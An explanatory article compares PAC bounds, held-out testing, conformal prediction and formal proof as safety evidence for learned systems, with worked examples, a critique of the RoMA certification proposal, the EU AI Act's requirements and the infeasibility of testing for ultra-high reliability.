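# When PAC bounds and other statistical guarantees can replace formal proof in high-stakes applications

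## What a PAC bound, a test result and a formal proof each promise

A statistical guarantee is a limit on how often a system fails, inferred from a random sample of its behaviour, with a small stated chance that the limit is wrong. A formal proof is a derivation, detailed enough for a computer to check, that a system meets a written requirement on every input a mathematical model allows. Engineers use both to argue that a system is safe before people depend on it. The best-known statistical guarantees in machine learning are called PAC, or "probably approximately correct", bounds. They grew out of a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984.

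A formal proof is stronger than a statistical guarantee, but for many systems, especially those that learn from data, nobody can produce one. Safety engineers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether a statistical guarantee can replace proof in these cases. The question comes up for driverless cars, aircraft and reactor software, medical screening, election audits, cryptography and language models. "Guarantee" covers several quite different claims in these fields, so it helps to start with a case small enough to work by hand.

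### A test without failures

A classifier passes or rejects welds on pressure vessels based on photographs. Its developers test it on 3,000 photographs picked at random from the production line and find no mistakes. What can they claim from this result?

A classifier that makes no errors in a test of about 3,000 welds may still make mistakes in use. One that gets one weld in 10,000 wrong has about a 74% chance of passing such a test without an error. The result does rule out an error rate as high as one weld in 100, because a classifier with that rate would have practically no chance of passing.

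A system's failure rate is the probability that it fails on one input, and epsilon (ε) is the limit that the developers want to claim for that rate. Delta (δ) is the probability, over the random draw of tests, that the procedure certifies a limit the system does not meet. The confidence is 1 − δ. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write the whole claim as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

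Suppose the true failure rate is exactly ε. One random test passes with probability 1 − ε, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. A worse system has a smaller chance still. So if the developers accept the system only when all n tests pass, they hold the chance of a wrong bound at δ or below by choosing n so that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

For small ε this works out at n ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε, where ln is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the smallest n that will do is 2,995. The 3,000 photographs therefore support the claim that the classifier fails on at most one weld in a thousand, with 95% confidence. The same rule gives the number of failure-free tests for stricter limits:

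| Limit on the failure rate (ε) | Tests at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) | Tests at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Extra confidence requires relatively few additional tests. At ε = 0.001, cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the number of tests from 2,995 to 13,809. Lowering the failure rate requires many more, since each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

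With δ at 5%, a classifier with a failure rate above one in a thousand has at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread this as a 95% chance that a particular classifier that passed is good. That reading is wrong because if a workshop produced only bad classifiers, every one that passed would be bad.

The zero-failure rule also works for comparing two systems. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) bounds the extra risk of swapping one version of a language model for another when both use rounded numbers to save memory. If the two versions agree on all n fresh texts, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the same rule solved for ε.

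### A test with some failures

Suppose the classifier gets three of the 3,000 welds wrong. The observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The standard tool for pass-or-fail results is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution. It is the failure rate at which the probability of three or fewer mistakes in 3,000 is δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that rate is 0.26%. With no mistakes, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure rule.

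Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit, which is the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) states it for a fixed model on held-out data (cases that the developers kept out of training). For the three bad welds, the limit is 0.1% plus 2.2%, or 2.3%, about nine times the Clopper-Pearson figure. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it suits tests that give partial credit. For rare yes-or-no failures, however, the limit is much higher than the test results justify, because it ignores how little those results vary. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper, related bound, based on a measure of the distance between two probabilities, which would give 0.31% here.

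### When the data also chose the model

The limit holds for the weld classifier because the developers finished it before they drew the 3,000 photographs. The calculation doesn't depend on the classifier's inner workings, so a lookup table and a network with a trillion parameters would get the same limit from the same clean test.

Suppose the developers train twenty versions, test them all on the same 3,000 photographs, and ship one that makes no mistakes. A version with a failure rate just above one in a thousand has nearly a 5% chance of passing this test. If all twenty have that failure rate and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To restore 95% confidence, the developers can allow each version a twentieth of δ, which increases the test to 5,989 photographs.

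Training is this kind of selection on an enormous scale. A learning algorithm picks one model out of all those it could have produced, and it picks by looking at the data. Write H for that set of possible models and |H| for its size. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sets out the steps. A model whose failure rate exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). Summed over every model in H, the chance that any bad one does so is at most |H|e^(−εn). Holding that at δ requires

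n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A PAC learning bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ (the "probably"), the model that training selects has an error of at most ε (the "approximately correct"). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of examples with which some learning algorithm can achieve this for every possible distribution of the data. Such a guarantee is also possible for an infinite set of models if its VC dimension is finite, meaning that there is a largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way.

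For a modern network, the formula requires too many examples to be practical. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. At ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 1.1 trillion examples, and the trained model must get all of them right. If no model in the set is perfect and the aim is to come within ε of the best one, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives a sample size that grows with 1/ε² and comes to some 220 trillion examples for the same network. A held-out test of the finished model, for the same ε and 95% confidence, requires 299 examples, all of which the model must get right.

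Researchers still pursue learning bounds, partly because labelled data may be so scarce that nobody wants to set any aside for testing. Learning theory was also developed to explain why a model works on new cases, which a held-out test cannot do.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The finite-class formula splits δ equally among all the models in H. Nothing forces an equal split. Before seeing the data, the developers can assign larger shares to some models than to others, as long as the shares add up to no more than the whole. If simple models get large shares and training happens to land on one, the bound improves. A natural choice is to give a model that takes L bits to describe a share of 2^(−L). Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the result for losses between 0 and Δ; for an error rate, where Δ = 1, it reads

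true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The penalty depends on the length of the shortest description of the model that anyone can find, instead of the number of parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. They start from a prior, a weighting over models that does not depend on the data, and the penalty grows with the distance between the prior and the weighting after training.

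For years, such bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning they allowed an error rate of 100% or no better than guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous bound, in 2017. By 2022, compression had lowered the error bound for one image classifier to 40.9% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

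The newest bounds for language models are much closer to measured error. Lamb and colleagues certify judges, language models that label another model's output safe or unsafe. They fine-tune existing guard models of up to 8 billion parameters by learning only a handful of numbers. The starting model adds nothing to L, because its weights predate the sample. For one 8-billion-parameter guard model, the whole update fits into 80 bits, the size of ten letters of plain text. On the largest benchmark, with 300,567 examples, their best certificate limits a judge's error to 16.9% with 95% confidence, and the judge's error on test data was 16.2%. With only 792 examples, the certified limits are between 36% and 40%, while the test errors are between 14% and 20%.

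The formula above explains the difference. An 80-bit description adds about one percentage point to the bound at 300,567 examples and about 19 points at 792. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, produces updates of at least 800,000 bits on the large benchmark. That adds at least 96 points, and Lamb and colleagues did find LoRA's bounds vacuous in every case.

A bound within one percentage point of the measured error is a real advance in theory, but the error it certifies is still about one verdict in six. The bound also did not clearly beat the simpler method of computing a bound from held-out test data. Lamb and colleagues found that the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about a tenth of the data on the two small benchmarks, and 1% on a benchmark of 28,984 examples. On the largest benchmark, the two methods stayed within three points of each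 other.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for a 4-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With between 438,908 and 2.5 million problems per subject, they certified accuracies 6 to 11 points below the measured ones. They note that nobody has shown the necessary compression for much larger models, and that their bounds do not hold for a different kind of problem. If they have labelled examples of the new kind, they can still bound the model's accuracy there. But that bound includes a Hoeffding term and no longer depends on the description length, which makes it a held-out test.

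Bounds on whole pretrained language models concern a different quantity, the average loss in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so earlier researchers treated each document as one example. Because models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, the bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss token by token instead. In its worked example, the measured loss is about 2 units, the certified loss is at most 1.8 units higher, and a bound becomes vacuous at about 11. The measured loss is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, the certified loss to choosing among 45, and a vacuous bound to guessing blindly among 50,000.

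Qiu and colleagues improved on this by describing a model through its training. A "student" model proposes its own training text, a stronger "teacher" picks which proposals to use, and the description records only the picks. For models with the usual balance of size and training data, the description takes about one bit per parameter, a figure that falls as the models grow. At one bit per parameter, the billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would need about 69 billion examples instead of 1.1 trillion. However, the description covers only the student, so it provides no certificate for a model trained in the ordinary way. A low prediction loss also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because a model can predict text well and still give a dangerous answer.

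So a developer with a finished system and a reasonable number of labelled cases has little reason to use a learning bound to certify it. Elsewhere in the debate about high-stakes systems, "PAC guarantee" nearly always means a test on fresh random samples.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to attach a guarantee to a model's answers. Suppose a second model names the type of defect in a weld. The developers take 999 photographs not used in training and score how badly each one's true defect type fits the model's output. They sort the scores and use the 950th smallest as a threshold. For a new photograph, they report every defect type whose score is no higher than the threshold. This set contains the true type with probability at least 95%, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces large sets. In general, for a miss rate of at most ε with n held-out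 cases, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. There is no separate δ, because the 95% averages over the draw of the 999 photographs as well as over the new weld. It also averages over easy and hard welds, so the guarantee can hold even if the sets miss common defects 1% of the time and a rare, dangerous one 60% of the time.

### Formal proof

A formal proof has no ε or δ because it shows that a program meets its specification on every input. The specification is a precise statement of what counts as correct, and someone must write it before anything can be proved. Take a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number x: if x is below zero it returns −x, and otherwise it returns x. Suppose the specification is that the result is never negative. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the result is x, which is not negative. If x is below zero,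 the result is −x, which is positive. These cases cover every whole number, so the proof is complete without running the program.

On a real computer, the program can still return a negative number. In Java, an ordinary integer has 32 bits and ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest value gives a number too large for this range, so the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648. Only this one input out of 4.3 billion violates the specification, and a test on 3,000 random integers would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. An attempt to prove the program correct in a model that includes 32-bit arithmetic would fail and could reveal the input. The earlier proof was valid, but it assumed ideal whole numbers, which have no size limit.

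The specification also has gaps. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies "never negative", whatever it was meant to compute. A proof covers every input, but only relative to the specification and model that people supply.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety requirements for robots and vehicles. Deterministic safety requires the system to be safe in every scenario s. Probabilistic safety requires the average of f(s), weighted by each scenario's probability P(s), to stay below a threshold, where f(s) is 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one. That average is the failure rate, and the threshold, which the paper writes as θ, is ε here. Only the second requirement depends on P(s), so a proof of deterministic safety holds however often each scenario occurs, whereas a limit on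 the failure rate can change completely when the mix of scenarios changes.

Specifications for learned systems are hard to write. Nobody can define in logic which arrays of pixels show a cracked weld, which is why developers train a classifier to find them. Bensalem and colleagues argue that this lack of specifications, together with the complexity of training, makes ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned models, even though conventional software may reach it. Researchers who prove properties of neural networks usually choose narrower ones, such as that no change below a certain size to a given picture alters the classification. Such a proof can hold even if the classifier gets that picture wrong.

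### What each guarantee assumes

All four guarantees are mathematical theorems that hold under certain conditions. In the table, "operational distribution" means the pattern of inputs that the system receives in real use.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test (zero-failure, Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding) | The failure rate of one finished system | The system was final before the tests; the tests are independent draws from the operational distribution; someone judged each result correctly |
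| PAC learning or PAC-Bayes bound | The failure rate of whichever model training selects | The training examples are independent draws from the operational distribution; the set of models, or the prior over it, does not depend on them |
| Conformal prediction | How often the reported set misses the truth, on average | The held-out cases and the new case come from the same source in no particular order; the model does not depend on the held-out cases |
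| Formal proof | Every violation of the specification | The specification captures what people need; the model matches the real system and its surroundings; the proof checker works |

Some of these conditions are easy to break without noticing. If all 3,000 weld photographs come from one shift, with one camera and one welder, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If the developers find a mistake, fix it and run the same photographs again, the photographs are no longer fresh. A change after the test can also void the result. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates hold only while the monitored model's weights, its method of choosing words, its standing instructions and the mix of user requests all stay the same. In practice, statistical guarantees most often fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use.

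### High stakes and their units

A use is "high-stakes" here if a failure can kill or injure people, do irreversible harm, or cause losses far larger than the cost of preventing them. Regulators and standards bodies set ε, which does not follow from the label alone, and they choose a unit that suits how the system works.

Requirements for systems that run continuously are stated per hour. For aircraft, He et al. cite one failure in a billion flight hours. Requirements for systems that wait for an emergency, such as a reactor's automatic shutdown, are stated per demand, meaning per occasion on which the system must act. Bensalem et al. take this measure from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 and point out that a classifier's probability of failure on demand equals its error rate on the operational distribution. For road vehicles the usual unit is the mile, though He et al. also quote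 a crash rate of 5 in 10 million per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

The zero-failure rule also works for rates per hour or per mile, with hours or miles of exposure replacing the number of tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers speak of ultra-high reliability when the required failure rate is below about one in ten million per hour. Converting between units requires knowing how the system is used. If a line inspects 500 welds an hour, a failure rate of one in a thousand welds means one wrong verdict every two hours on average. How many of those verdicts let a dangerous vessel through depends on how many welds are bad and on who checks them afterwards.

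## The case for accepting a proven limit on the failure rate

He and colleagues want developers of driverless cars and household robots to prove that their systems fail rarely enough, rather than that they never fail. Developers now mostly test their systems at length without proving any limit on the failure rate.

According to He and colleagues, two difficulties put deterministic safety out of reach. First, the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. A driverless car has to cope with different cities, weather and road layouts, and a household robot has to work in homes its developers have never seen. Second, dangerous scenarios are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them, and developers struggle even to identify the cases a proof must handle. Existing proof methods take too long on large networks, or they save time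 by assuming the worst and then reject behaviour that is safe. Despite decades of work, no driverless car that He and colleagues know of has been shown to be free of crashes in real traffic.

A limit on the failure rate is easier to prove than the absence of any failures, and the thresholds that He et al. cite for aircraft and driverless cars already allow some failures. Developers can also work towards a strict limit in stages by proving whatever limit the current system supports, correcting the failures they find, and then proving a lower limit.

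### Two ways to prove a limit

One method uses what He and colleagues call an intermediate model, a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For a car, for example, the developers pick a set of positions and speeds that contains no crash, and sample many situations that start inside it. If the car stays inside the set every time, a PAC argument puts an upper limit on the probability that its next step will take it outside. But the method treats everything outside the set as unsafe, although most of it is harmless, so the proven limit can be far above the true failure rate. The developers also have to make explicit assumptions about, for example, how other drivers behave, and a wrong assumption can hide the rare cases that cause crashes.

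The other method samples scenarios directly and counts the failures. Since crashes are rare, researchers sometimes study near misses instead. One measure is the post-encroachment time, which is the gap between one road user leaving a point and another arriving at it. A gap below zero means a crash. Researchers record the shortest gaps, fit the curve that extreme value theory predicts for them, and use it to estimate the probability of a gap below zero. This lets them estimate a crash rate from data that contains no crashes. He et al. warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice and that errors in fitting the curve affect the result.

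Proponents favour direct sampling, combined with formal proof where possible. Developers would prove the system safe in one region of scenarios and test it in the rest. Suppose the proved region covers 99% of driving. The failure rate in the other 1% could then be a hundred times ε, the limit on the overall failure rate, without pushing the total above ε, so developers would need only about a hundredth as many tests, all drawn from that 1%.

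The proven limit must also allow for three sources of error: the sample is finite, the modelled mix of scenarios differs from the real one, and the system may behave differently in a simulator than on the road. The usual confidence formulas cover only the first. The second is especially troublesome. A simple allowance for it, suggested by He and colleagues, is the largest gap between the modelled and real distributions. If a traffic model puts a thousandth of the total probability in the wrong place, this allowance alone can reach 0.1%, and no amount of simulated driving could then prove a limit below one in a thousand. Their paper leaves tighter methods to future research. It describes how such a proof could work but doesn't contain one for any car or robot.

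### Testing the system and its learned parts

Bensalem and colleagues made an earlier version of this argument in 2023. They considered deterministic guarantees infeasible because the real environment is too uncertain. They also thought failures in neural networks are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect network.

They proposed verification in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system to find hazards that arise when its parts interact, then examine the learned components in detail. The system's requirements contain statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", each with its own ε and δ, and the engineers work out what these values imply for the whole system. If the camera software's errors are unrelated to failures elsewhere, its average failure rate is enough. If those errors tend to coincide with other failures, for instance because heavy rain both hides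 pedestrians and lengthens braking distances, the engineers need a guarantee for each individual image.

Bensalem and colleagues also propose running each network alongside a monitor that compares new inputs with past ones. The monitor groups similar past cases into "boxes", which it marks as good or bad according to whether the network handled them correctly. It accepts the network's decision on a new input that falls in a good box and rejects the decision if the input falls in a bad one. The number of past cases in a box gives a PAC bound on errors there, and a separate bound limits how often future inputs will fall outside the known boxes. In the 2023 paper, they left combining these bounds into one guarantee to later work. They also noted that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting every input, but the network would then be useless. A low failure rate for a monitored system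 therefore means little unless its developers also state how often the monitor rejects the network's decisions.

### A failure limit set by a regulator

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, turn the idea into a certification scheme. They complain that laws on AI require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets ε for a given use, along with the range of input variations the system must handle, such as sensor noise or different wordings of a question. They regard this as a value judgement that engineers cannot make alone. They compare it to setting speed limits, which reflect how many road deaths society tolerates in exchange for mobility.

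A developer or an independent assessor then tests the system with a statistical tool. The system passes only if the tool's upper limit on the failure rate is at most ε. The tool needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body can test a model whose owner keeps its design secret, and repeat the test after each major update. Levy and Perl also see value in a certificate that a second test can contradict. The usual paperwork describes procedures and makes no refutable claim about the system's behaviour.

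Most of these advantages would hold for any sound statistical test. Levy and Perl chose a tool called RoMA, and most of the scheme's technical problems come from that choice.

### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

RoMA stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it to estimate how often small random changes to an input make a classifier give a wrong answer. It works on one image at a time:

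1. Make many copies of the image, typically 1,000, and change the pixels of each copy by small random amounts.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
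4. Calculate how much of the fitted curve lies above the score that counts as a failure.

In one example, the wrong-label scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz counted a wrong label as a failure only if its score exceeded 0.6, because they expected a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. RoMA's estimated failure rate for such random changes is therefore 4%.

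The curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. Even if none of 1,000 copies fails, the zero-failure rule can't establish a limit below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Levy and Katz rejected direct counting because it would take too many samples.

A regulator needs a figure for more than one image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended RoMA to whole categories, such as all pictures of airplanes, in a tool called *gRoMA*. It samples images from the category, discards any that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in that average. Separate figures for each category are useful because an overall average can hide large differences. In the original RoMA experiments, random changes caused failures almost five times as often for cats as for trucks.

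The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per category and a network with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Average robustness ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. These scores leave out the 6.3% of ordinary images that the network misclassified without added noise, so a certificate based on them would omit the most common failures.

The error margin was also five percentage points, so even the best category has a proven failure limit of about 5%, not 0.09%. This margin depends on Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz's assumption that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, which they justified with a normal curve. For scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 100 images gives a margin of about 12 points at 95% confidence.

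### What the normal curve leaves out

The bounds in the previous section hold for any distribution of the data, but RoMA's result holds only if the wrong-label scores follow a normal curve far beyond the range of the sample. The highest of 1,000 values from a normal curve is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, while a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to six. Between three and six standard deviations, RoMA's result relies on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on observed scores.

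Suppose one changed copy in 10,000 triggers a fault that makes the network give a wrong label a score of 0.9. The other copies' scores follow a normal curve, with the failure threshold six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it does, RoMA would estimate a failure rate of about one in a billion, when the true rate is 100,000 times higher.

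Levy and Katz reply that RoMA checks the fit with the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to the extremes of a distribution, and gives no result when the fit is poor. This prevents some errors. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images produced normally distributed scores at first, and even with rescaling, RoMA completed only 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another. But the test uses only the scores in the sample, so it can't detect a fault that the sample missed. Levy and Perl concede that a sample may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

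The normal curve may be unnecessary for moderately low failure rates. Levy and Katz ran 1,000 randomly changed copies of each of 10,000 images in 37 minutes. At that speed, 3 million copies of one image would take about 11 minutes. If none failed, the zero-failure rule would support a limit of one in a million for random changes to that image, at 95% confidence and without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. A limit of one in a billion would take about eight days. Direct counting could therefore replace RoMA in Levy and Perl's scheme, at least for single images, but it wouldn't reduce the number of different images needed to draw conclusions about a whole category.

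RoMA also excludes malicious inputs by design. Levy and Katz had in mind natural faults, such as a scratched lens or a broken data link, and argued that aircraft are more likely to encounter these than images crafted by an attacker. Levy and Perl defend the exclusion on the grounds that the certificate is meant to measure ordinary reliability. This is reasonable for a sealed component in an aircraft but much less so for a public chatbot, where an attacker may be able to search for the one harmful input in a million instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

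### Comparison with exact counting

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with exact counting. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which splits the input space into smaller and smaller regions until a formal verifier can show that each region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The fraction of the space that the unsafe regions fill is the exact failure rate for inputs drawn uniformly from it. The method quickly becomes too slow as networks grow.

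*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) reports that RoMA agreed with exact counting to within one percentage point on six small artificial networks, with two layers of 32 neurons each. On all five of the much larger networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, RoMA finished in 10 to 15 minutes, but exact counting was still unfinished after 24 hours, so there was no exact answer to compare with. The experiment therefore doesn't support Levy and Perl, who cite it for the claim that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks and took under 16 minutes where exact counting took hours.

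The ACAS Xu estimates have some independent support. Marzari and colleagues had also developed a faster, approximate method, which gives a range that contains the true failure rate with at least 99% confidence. RoMA's five estimates, from 0.8% to 2.8%, each fall within the corresponding range. But the ranges are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, and each estimate is in the lowest fifth of its range.

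This evidence supports using RoMA to estimate common failures. The exact failure rates of the six small networks were between 10.6% and 95.4%. For the network with the lowest rate, RoMA's estimate was 9.6%, one percentage point too low. That error matters little at such rates, but it is 10,000 times as large as a limit of one in a million. None of the networks with a known failure rate had failures rare enough to test the far end of the normal curve.

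Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal curve for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they added typing errors, the scores were not normal even after rescaling, but RoMA's estimates still came within 0.2 points of the results of checking every possible one-letter error. The failure rates were again high, at around 6%.

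Levy and Perl accept that a certificate is invalid when the scores don't fit the curve. They suggest that assessors either check every input, which is rarely possible, or narrow the range of inputs to one where the scores do fit and state clearly what the certificate leaves out. For a language model, that could mean testing similar words instead of typing errors. But users will still make typing errors, so the certificate would cover the failures the tool can measure and leave out others that are just as likely.

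### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set ε at one failure in a billion hours, the figure used in aviation, and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each condition i has its own failure limit ε_i and a weight ω_i for how often it occurs, and together they must satisfy

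ω₁ε₁ + ω₂ε₂ + ω₃ε₃ ≤ ε.

A rare condition can therefore have a higher failure limit than a common one. The developers run gRoMA on pictures of pedestrians for each condition, and the system passes if the total is within the limit. If it fails, they can see which condition contributed too much to the total and retrain the network on it.

The example is only a plan, as Levy and Perl did not test a braking system and leave a full trial to future work. The plan's units also don't match, because its limit is per hour while RoMA estimates failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every error on an image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A real braking system combines many images and could tolerate some errors, but the plan doesn't explain how to convert one rate into the other.

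Levy and Perl say that one advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is that developers can calculate in advance how many samples they need, but they don't give the number for this example. At 99% confidence, a limit of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, even if the estimated failure rate is zero for every one, while the zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious and might force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. They hope that conformal prediction or other methods without distributional assumptions will eventually help.

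Their general reply to these objections is that the weaknesses show where the scheme applies but do not undermine it. This is a fair defence of the two-stage structure, which doesn't depend on RoMA, but not of the braking example, where neither the normal curve nor the error margin can support a limit of one in a billion.

### What EU law requires

Levy and Perl wrote their proposal with the EU's AI Act in mind. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and courts. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to test these systems before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use.

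The Act therefore allows statistical evidence and doesn't require formal proof, but it sets no value for ε or δ. Levy and Perl add that it doesn't specify what form the evidence must take, and that developers largely certify their own systems. A RoMA certificate could supply part of the evidence on robustness, but it couldn't cover all of Article 15, which also requires measures against inputs designed to mislead a model. These articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, so the braking system in the example would fall under different rules.

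None of these duties is in force yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they begin in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes only delayed them. Levy and Perl argue that the urgent task is to agree on acceptable failure rates, which no major jurisdiction had done for high-risk AI when they wrote in April 2026.

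## The case that testing cannot show extreme reliability

A regulator who sets a failure limit needs a way to check that a system meets it. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible test can do this for the strictest limits. They calculated how long developers would have to test the software that controls an aircraft, and found that neither fixing bugs nor adding backup programs shortens the test enough to make it feasible.

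Software failures can be described by a rate, even though a program with a bug usually gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input, because nobody can predict when that input will next arrive. If a bug appears only when an aircraft lands in a certain crosswind with one sensor broken, it will cause failures as irregularly as those conditions occur.

### The time a test would take

Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 (one in a billion) during a 10-hour flight. They assume that failures arrive at a constant rate. For a system that only just meets the requirement, the average time to a failure is then

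10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^10 hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Testing several copies side by side divides the time by the number of copies, so 10 copies would take 114,000 years to produce one failure and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A single failure is also weak evidence. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence takes three times as long, which is 342 years with 10,000 copies.

This requirement is ten times stricter than the usual aircraft figure of one failure in a billion hours. At the usual figure, testing the 10,000 copies would still take 34 years.

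Butler and Finelli thought that few projects could afford more than ten copies, because each was an expensive set of redundant computers. Simulated copies are much cheaper, and a million of them running in real time would accumulate 10^10 hours in about 14 months. But the simulator would have to produce dangerous conditions as often as real flights do. If its designers leave out a condition that arises on one flight in a million, and the software can't handle it, the true failure rate is far above one in a billion even if every simulated flight succeeds. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every test, which can take longer than running the software.

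### Why fixing bugs doesn't help enough

Developers normally repair each bug they find, so the latest version of a program should be better than its test record suggests. Reliability growth models predict the latest version's failure rate from the record of successive repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. According to a line fitted to the data, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

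The flight requirement is much stricter. A control system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in 10 hours, so it may fail on at most one input in 360 trillion. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. But they can't remove a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, they would wait about 340,000 years for that bug alone. For five other programs from the same experiment, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

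Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Debugging has diminishing returns because developers tend to find the bugs that cause the most frequent failures first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command-and-control system. Its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds, so nearly twelve times the testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

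A repair can also introduce a new bug, possibly worse than the one it removes, and growth models mostly assume this doesn't happen. For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers this a more serious problem than the diminishing returns. His cautious alternative is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair, so the developers again depend on the zero-failure test.

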